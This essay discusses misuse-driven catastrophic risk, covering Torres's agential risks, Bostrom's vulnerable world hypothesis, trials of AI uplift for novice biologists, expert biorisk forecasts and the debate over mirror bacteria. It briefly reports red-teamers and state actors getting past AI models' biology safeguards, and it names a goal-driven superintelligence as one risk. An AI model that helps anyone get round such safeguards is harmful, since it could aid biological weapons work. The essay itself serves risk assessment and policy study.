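Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world in which everyone has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and accept their own death. That excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it, and it excludes Aum, whose members expected to survive.

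Torres considers five kinds of agent that might still bring about an existential catastrophe. One is a superintelligent AI with its own goals, though that would be a loss of control rather than misuse. Another is people with private grievances, such as the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres also lists ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society, not the human race. A state would be more likely to impose a lasting world tyranny than to seek extinction.

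Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed the button, but he is guessing, since both are dead. There is better evidence about groups. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate sect killed themselves in 1997 and harmed nobody else, while other movements have wanted the world destroyed but expected to survive. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. He still expected apocalyptic movements to grow, because they tend to arise under extreme social stress, which he thought climate change and rapid technological change would increase.

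Unlike pressing a button, a real attempt to devastate civilisation would probably take years of organised work. It would require a wish to do it, the persistence to keep at it, and the means to succeed. Nobody on the public record has had all three. Aum had something like the wish, and it persisted, but the group lacked the means. Rosenau, writing in 2001, knew of no other group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A 2005 RAND report on whether terrorists might acquire nuclear weapons, cited by Reader, named only Aum and al-Qaeda as groups of unmatched commitment.

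The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are a warning about insiders. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, he had skill and access that Aum never had, but some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which doesn't suggest that the sender wanted mass death.

States have had the means to cause mass death. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them. *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2015) reports that the scientists' work was compartmentalised, that some of them falsified results to avoid punishment, and that KGB agents informed on them to political leaders. The programme still produced anthrax by the hundreds of tons, and smallpox and plague by the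 scores of tons. Foreign governments knew very little about it until a scientist defected in 1989. Governments generally want weapons they can control, because they want a living country to rule after the war, but smallpox and plague are contagious and can spread across borders. Soviet leaders did not want to end humanity, but they were prepared to hold weapons whose effects they might not have been able to limit.

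### The vulnerable world hypothesis

So far, weapons on that scale have required a state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if they no longer did. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. According to the EA Forum, an online discussion site, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expressed an early version of this worry in a speech in the House of Lords in 1945.

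Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also cannot reliably cooperate to solve problems when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

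Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but most of his argument is about the weaker one. He leaves open whether the weaker version is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

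He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups carry it out | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use weapons that could devastate civilisation | Whoever strikes first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation |
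| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful | The climate reacts far more strongly to greenhouse gases than it really does |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users discover too late | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

Types 1 and 2a are mainly about misuse, Type 2b is structural harm, and Type 0 is an accident.

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion, belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment could deter. He bases this on the variety of human character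 rather than on a survey. Some people act from hatred, some from delusion, some for ransom, and a few just to see what would happen.

Civilisation could fall even if nobody wanted everyone dead. If anyone could easily destroy a city, several hundred people could each destroy one for different reasons. The rarity of groups like Aum is therefore much less reassuring if such destruction is easy than if it is difficult.

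### Many actors, each with a small chance

Suppose N people or groups can each cause a global catastrophe, and each has the same small probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability that a particular one does not is 1 − p. If they act independently, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for p.

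| Capable actors (N) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, ten times as many actors means about ten times the risk. As the number of actors grows further, the risk levels off because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even if each actor is almost certain to do no harm, there can be enough of them to make the total risk too high.

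The formula assumes that new actors are as dangerous as existing ones. If the number of capable actors grew from 100 to 1,000 but the average p fell to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk would stay at about 1 per cent. The average could also rise if the first people with the ability were vetted government scientists and later ones were not. Actors are also not independent. One attack may inspire others, and a single improvement in policing or medicine may hinder everyone at once.

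The formula also treats p as known. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or, because of some obstacle nobody can overcome, zero. With 10,000 actors, the yearly risk is then about 32 per cent instead of 63, and adding more actors can't raise it above 50. Nobody knows p even roughly, so the formula can't be used to estimate how large the danger is, but it does show why the number of capable actors matters.

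### Reasons to expect less

After the Tokyo attack, many American officials expected a wave of similar ones. Reader records that the US government spent billions of dollars between 1998 and 2001 on protection against chemical and biological weapons. A few specialists disagreed with the new emphasis, including David Rapoport, who called it a costly mistake and wanted planning to stay focused on conventional weapons. In September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people using hijacked airliners, not chemical or biological weapons.

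Most terrorists don't want mass death. The Irish Republican Army often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off, because it wanted a political settlement and heavy casualties would have repelled its supporters. Religious groups such as Aum lacked that restraint, but they are few. Limited aims are only a partial safeguard because, as Torres points out, people who want a limited disaster may cause a much larger one by mistake.

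In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that planning around very unlikely extremes may lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. Hanson's request for data is fair, but a black ball would be a break with past trends, so the absence of a trend is weaker evidence against a black ball than against a gradual increase in danger.

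Defence improves as well. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines in use within a year of the virus's discovery. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once affordable protection exists, and doubts only that protection will always arrive in time. There is still no good defence against a large nuclear attack.

The best reason for doubt is that people who want mass death seldom have the ability to cause it. Daniel Gerstein, a former US homeland security official, wrote in 2015 that the world was "one rogue microbiologist" away from a devastating biological attack. Philip Egert, a reviewer of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, replies that no known research or weapons programme supports this. The work has taken organised teams, and each extra member may quarrel, leave or talk to the police. That protection would weaken if AI let one person do the work of a team. Researchers have begun to test whether it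 can.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an engineered disease is to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites both a study that rates the chance as extremely low and Ord's estimate, which puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure also covers accidents and weapons made by states, so it doesn't measure the danger from small groups alone.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four broad ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting all technological development would be close to impossible, and he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the threats or at least soon after them.

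Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering four powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one, a gap of about 0.3 powers of ten, or 7.5 per cent of the scale.

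He therefore focuses mainly on far more effective policing and a global authority that could make states cooperate. His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. Because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, he raises the possibility of building it in advance and keeping it mostly unused.

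Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots and that a world government in the wrong hands might never permit an alternative, but he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The powers are harder to accept because his definition of devastation includes the loss of 15 per cent of the world's people, from which the world might recover, whereas worldwide surveillance could become permanent. The case for the Panopticon is much stronger if the technology could kill everyone.

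He also suggests narrower measures against biological dangers, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and limiting the most sensitive services to a few closely monitored suppliers. These would work best in a technology's early years, while only specialists could use it. They would protect against far fewer dangers than the Panopticon, but voters could still repeal them.

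## Trials of AI help with laboratory biology

If Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed for lack of skill, AI that supplies the skill could remove an important protection. Many researchers and officials fear that AI will let people with little training do work that once took a team of experienced biologists, so that more people could start a pandemic on purpose. Several research groups have tested part of this claim by measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than with their existing resources, usually the internet.

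### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such test in a real laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The team recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

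Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Everyone received safety training and a short course in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. Three tasks, which the researchers called the core, used low-risk materials to simulate parts of the process of making a virus. The team publicly registered its main measure of success beforehand, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid part of the cost and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

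Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

That doesn't prove that AI was useless. With only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success rates this low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

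There were signs of a modest benefit in parts of the work. In one core task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, which was significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The share of participants reaching each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (The summary on Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives 16 of 17.) The exception was the final step of another core task, where the AI group did slightly worse.

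Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report. The estimate still suggests that the models of that time were unlikely to have a large effect on novices.

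Before the result was known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They misjudged both the benefit of AI and how hard the work would be for everyone. As the weeks went by, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

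In a post for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, a co-author of the trial writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. He or she values the trial for establishing how novices perform without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, policymakers will have a baseline to compare it with.

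An earlier pilot had suggested something similar. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared staff members who had AI with others who had only the internet. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. There were some hints that AI helped, but about ten participants were too few to show much either way.

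### Large gains on a computer

The results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better on seven of the eight sets. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

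The figure of 4.16 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so novices with AI were right about 3.4 times as often but still got most answers wrong. The AI models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the one set where AI brought no benefit, the researchers had given every participant the central scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of AI's advantage.

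Both studies can be right, because they measured different abilities. They used much the same AI models, so a difference in models does not explain the gap between their results. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find and reason about information. Active Site measured whether people could also do the work by hand, over weeks, and notice when something had gone wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley found that people learn much laboratory skill only in person, and a chatbot can describe a skill well without giving the reader any practice in it.

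The two studies also measured success differently. In a test, each right answer counts separately, but Active Site's main measure required success at three tasks in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that each task has an independent 40 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all three is then 6.4 per cent. If AI raises the chance for each task to 45 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises to 9.1 per cent. That is a gain of more than two fifths, but in a group of 77 it means about seven successes instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Active Site could therefore have got a null result even if AI gave a small real benefit.

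Even so, the laboratory result is the better guide to what a novice could do in the summer of 2025, because an attack requires physical work. It may overstate the danger in some respects. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. The trial also used models without the safety filters that developers put on their public versions.

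### Experts, newer models and intent

Neither study measured how much AI helps people who are already skilled. Experts need less help than novices, but they are much closer to being dangerous and better at recognising wrong answers. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks and found gains from AI too small to distinguish from chance. But in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written exercise with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Both tests were on paper, and METR's author considers a laboratory trial with teams of experts harder to run and more urgent.

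The Active Site result is also quickly going out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and AI has improved a great deal since. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The best of them beat biologists with doctorates by up to 60 per cent on the institute's open-ended questions. The odds of writing a feasible plan for a piece of virus work were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. The models still struggled to complete some longer design tasks without help.

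The same institute has hinted at stronger results in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, which came from internal studies. The institute had not published the details at the time, so it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, some of them without AI.

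Trials can only help to estimate how many people are able to do the laboratory work. Active Site's participants were paid volunteers, and a finding that students improve with AI would not show how many people want a pandemic, or how many of those would persist through months of failure.

In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named terrorists developing biological weapons, or even new pathogens, as the greatest concern about the misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He added that AI's potential to help make such weapons had not yet been realised, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He worried that fairly unsophisticated people might gain new abilities if governments failed to set effective limits. MI5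 now hosts an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute's technical staff, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Anthropic reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted five instances in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic said that intent was difficult to determine because the same work can serve medicine. It took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" do significant research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attacks. These actors are a different worry from the lone novice in the trials,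 and Anthropic can't tell how common either is because it sees only its own users.

Safeguards have become stronger but remain uneven. Nearly 90 per cent of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign that the safeguards of the time had hindered them. The UK AI Security Institute later found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of malicious request. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Anthropic's latest models restrict answers to biological questions when people could misuse the information. Such restrictions do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and alter, which the institute placed only four to eight months behind the best commercial ones.

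Forecasts of the overall danger vary with who is asked and when. In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI came to match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. They also thought that stricter controls on AI and on orders of synthetic genetic material could bring the risk back down to 0.4 per cent.

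These experts were asked before the Active Site results came out, and other forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in that trial. A fivefold increase may therefore have been too high for the models of 2025. Only new laboratory trials could show whether it is too high for the models of late 2026.

### From an attack to an existential catastrophe

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is very far from an existential catastrophe, but discussions of AI and biology often conflate the two. A biological attack may not spread at all. Anthrax, which was sent in letters in 2001, does not pass from person to person. Even a pandemic that kills millions may leave civilisation standing. Covid-19 killed between 15 and 30 million people by most estimates of excess deaths, which makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold, but this was well under 1 per cent of humanity. To be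 existential, a pandemic would have to kill everyone, or do so much damage that the survivors never recovered, which history gives some reason to doubt.

The chance of an existential catastrophe from a human-caused pandemic is the chance that such a pandemic occurs multiplied by the chance that it would be existential. The uplift trials are evidence only about the first probability, because they measured whether novices could repeat work that trained biologists already know how to do. A disease that threatened the whole species would have to be far worse than any in recorded history, and a state programme or a group of experts seems a more likely source for it than a novice using a chatbot.

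Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the next century covers both parts, and is a judgement that he says could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He puts natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, since humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. He rates engineered pandemics as much more likely, partly because of the large weapons programmes of the past, repeated escapes from secure laboratories, and the speed at which biotechnology is becoming cheaper and more widely available.

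In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made three estimates of the risk of extinction. The first drew on an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer for an engineered pandemic was 2 per cent by 2100, close to Ord's figure. For the second, they took estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction. For the third, they extended the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that would kill nearly everyone. The second and third methods gave much lower risks, between about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 12,500 per century.

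The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Ord's figure is far too high. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog, he accepts that biological attacks could be very serious but objects that Ord offers little evidence for the step from a terrible pandemic to an existential one. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach people on remote islands, in Antarctic stations and on submarines, as well as people who had taken shelter in advance. Governments and individuals would be doing all they could to stop it. Few species are known to have died out from disease alone. Thorstad also finds little support in Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose estimates depend on a casual survey, an assumed fraction, and a curve extrapolated well beyond its data.

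Defenders of a higher estimate reply that Ord's figure includes a permanent collapse, so it does not require everyone to die, even on remote islands. They also argue that the record of natural diseases is weak evidence about deliberate ones, because nobody was working to make the natural ones worse. And some specialists say they have stronger reasons for concern that they can't responsibly publish. Secrecy may well be right, but outsiders can't check the claim and have no obligation to accept it.

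Two people could agree about how much AI adds to the danger of an epidemic and still differ more than two hundredfold about the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths stayed at the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 1.5 per cent for a century, the world could expect one or two such epidemics in that time. To match Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk, about one in 45 of these epidemics would have to cause extinction or permanent collapse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one in 10,000, which would put the risk over the century at about 1 in 6,700.

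One in 45 looks high for a category that begins at 100,000 deaths, since epidemics and pandemics that killed hundreds of times as many people left humanity's future intact. But biology is changing so fast that it is hard to be sure of a very low figure. Somebody who trusts the lowest estimates but gives a 10 per cent chance that Ord is right should put the risk at about 1 in 300. Thorstad could fairly answer that the same reasoning would make a substantial risk of almost anything that someone confidently fears. Ord's number is hard to defend as more than a personal judgement, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second estimate is not much firmer. It would rise a hundredfold if one pandemic in 100 were existential instead of one in 10,000, and nobody has the data to choose between those two rates.

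## Mirror bacteria: a danger named before it could be built

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, which have never existed. They would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, and people, animals and plants might all lack defences against them. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to make such bacteria. Their article in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life" (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), concluded that nobody should make them unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

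Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" parts and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once, so mirror life will exist only if people make it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say that scientists might be able to make it in ten to thirty years.

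### How the scientists changed their minds

The first warning came in 1992. Chemists had just made a mirror-image protein, and other chemists at Purdue University pointed out that a whole mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists paid little attention, since nobody could make one.

The journalist Stephen Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. The group hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. The foundation awarded 4 million dollars to one such project that year, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. John Glass, a synthetic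 biologist who was at the meeting, later recalled that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease had attended.

At about the same time, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological dangers, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping he had missed something. Relman found no mistake, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group was presenting the danger to experts as a hypothesis and asking them to refute it.

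Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He then saw that the earlier stages of the immune response, in which immune cells first detect an invader, depend on handedness. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, also changed her mind, and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. These changes of mind are some evidence that the risk is real, since people rarely give up their own research without a reason. But they are not independent, because the same argument passed from person to person.

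### Why the harm might not stop at people

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a defence that works against one form may not work against its mirror image, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would survive and multiply until they killed the host. Many disease-causing microbes are adapted to particular hosts, but one that immune systems barely detected might not need such adaptation, so the same microbe could infect people, livestock, wild animals and crops.

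Outside the body, viruses and other microbes kill ordinary bacteria in huge numbers. Mirror bacteria would probably escape many of them. Mirror bacteria could not use some of the food that ordinary bacteria live on, but the article argues that having fewer predators might make up for this in some environments. They could then spread like an invasive species. The article "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

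Mirror bacteria living in soil and water could keep infecting people and other species for as long as they persisted there, and could evolve as they spread. A pandemic, by contrast, usually subsides as people become immune, and farms can keep producing food because the disease leaves most other species alone. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that new drugs and vaccines for people should be possible, though very hard to supply in time. Protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

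Thorstad's point that people on remote islands or in shelters would escape a pandemic is therefore weaker here. Survivors would still need crops and animals, and the source of infection would still be there when they came out. If the worst case is right, these problems could turn a global catastrophe into an existential one. But Adamala and colleagues don't predict human extinction or give a probability for any outcome.

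### Experiment and inference

The best experimental evidence concerns single molecules. In laboratory studies, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Drug developers value mirror molecules because they last longer in the body and provoke a milder reaction. Ireland reports some evidence from computer simulations that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria.

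Mirror bacteria's resistance to the viruses that normally infect bacteria is a strong inference, because a virus reproduces by using its host's machinery, and machinery of the wrong handedness could not copy it. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, calls this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

The argument is weaker for a whole bacterium than for isolated molecules. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans, which the immune system uses to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Unlike proteins and DNA, glycans occur in nature in both left- and right-handed forms. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, therefore suggests that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research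 organisation that is worried about mirror life, wants scientists to test this next and says they could do so without getting closer to creating a mirror organism.

The claim that mirror bacteria would spread through the world's ecosystems is inferred entirely from microbial ecology and the behavior of invasive species. No one can test it directly without making and releasing the organism. Better experiments on immunity could weaken the case for concern a good deal, or strengthen it, but they could never show how bad the worst outcome would be.

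### Meetings, funders and calls for a moratorium

The authors had briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before they published. Afterwards they helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organises discussion of the risk. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed limits on their own work in 1975. The 2025 participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed, and the US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request.

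UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because knowledge of how to reproduce such an organism could spread quickly once one existed.

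Nearly all of this is voluntary. Fady told Ireland in early 2026 he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life. He thought a moratorium was an uncontroversial first step. An international group is preparing recommendations for governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page. The group's four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and a senior scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

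The number of organisations that have expressed concern makes the agreement look broader than it is. The World Health Organization's account relies heavily on the Science article. Two of the Carnegie group's four chairs signed that article, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides the group's staff support. The fund gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving, which had paid for Esvelt's early work. None of this makes the warning wrong, but few of these bodies have examined the biology for themselves.

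### The scientists who disagree

Some critics think the danger is too remote or uncertain to act on. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, ranks it at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he would like more research. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside very controlled conditions (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, calls the concerns "very theoretical" and considers research bans premature (Wikipedia, *Mirror-image life*).

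Esvelt replies that no one has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could be catastrophic, and that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst. That goes too far, given the doubts about glycans, but he is right that how far off the danger is has little bearing on how large it would be.

In a Nature comment article, Zhu (2025) is more worried about losing useful research. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, and he imagines further uses in data storage and in breaking down plastic. He compares early limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He argues that if hypothetical dangers this distant justified a moratorium, so would many others in physics, chemistry and computer science. He would prefer governments to regulate only after an agreed scientific milestone, when they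 would know more.

Adamala and colleagues had already exempted most of the work Zhu defends. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for medicine or research, because a molecule can't reproduce. The disagreement is over a few lines of work that would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Some of the 38 would stop this work, and Zhu would not. Several critics, including Zhu, work on mirror molecules and have something to lose from strict limits, but they also know the field best.

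Waiting for a milestone is reasonable only if there will still be enough time afterward to agree on rules and enforce them. Experts can badly misjudge how much time remains, as most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did with AI's progress in virology.

### Accident first, misuse second

The warning was mainly about well-meaning people. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report published with the Science article concluded that ordinary scientific progress would probably lead to mirror life if nobody objected. Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror bacteria could never escape. In that story the catastrophe would be an accident, and mirror life would be what Bostrom calls a Type 0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden danger.

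Scientists could design mirror bacteria that survive only in a laboratory, which would reduce the danger from a leak. But Adamala and colleagues argue that someone intent on misuse could undo such safeguards much more easily than anyone could create the first mirror bacterium. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health, describe this as the difference between making the bacteria safe and making them secure.

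They find it hard to imagine many people wanting such a weapon, since it would also attack its owner's country and crops. That leaves mainly extremists who want as much harm as possible, although the Soviet Union's stocks of smallpox and plague suggest that a state may also hold weapons it can't fully control. On present evidence, misuse is the smaller part of the danger, but it still matters because it undermines the most obvious compromise, which is to build mirror bacteria carefully.

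### Finding a danger early, and telling people

Thirty-two years passed between the first warning and a thorough study. The idea was in print all that time, but chemists, cell biologists and immunologists each knew only part of what they needed to judge it. Once they shared what they knew, they reached a conclusion within a few years.

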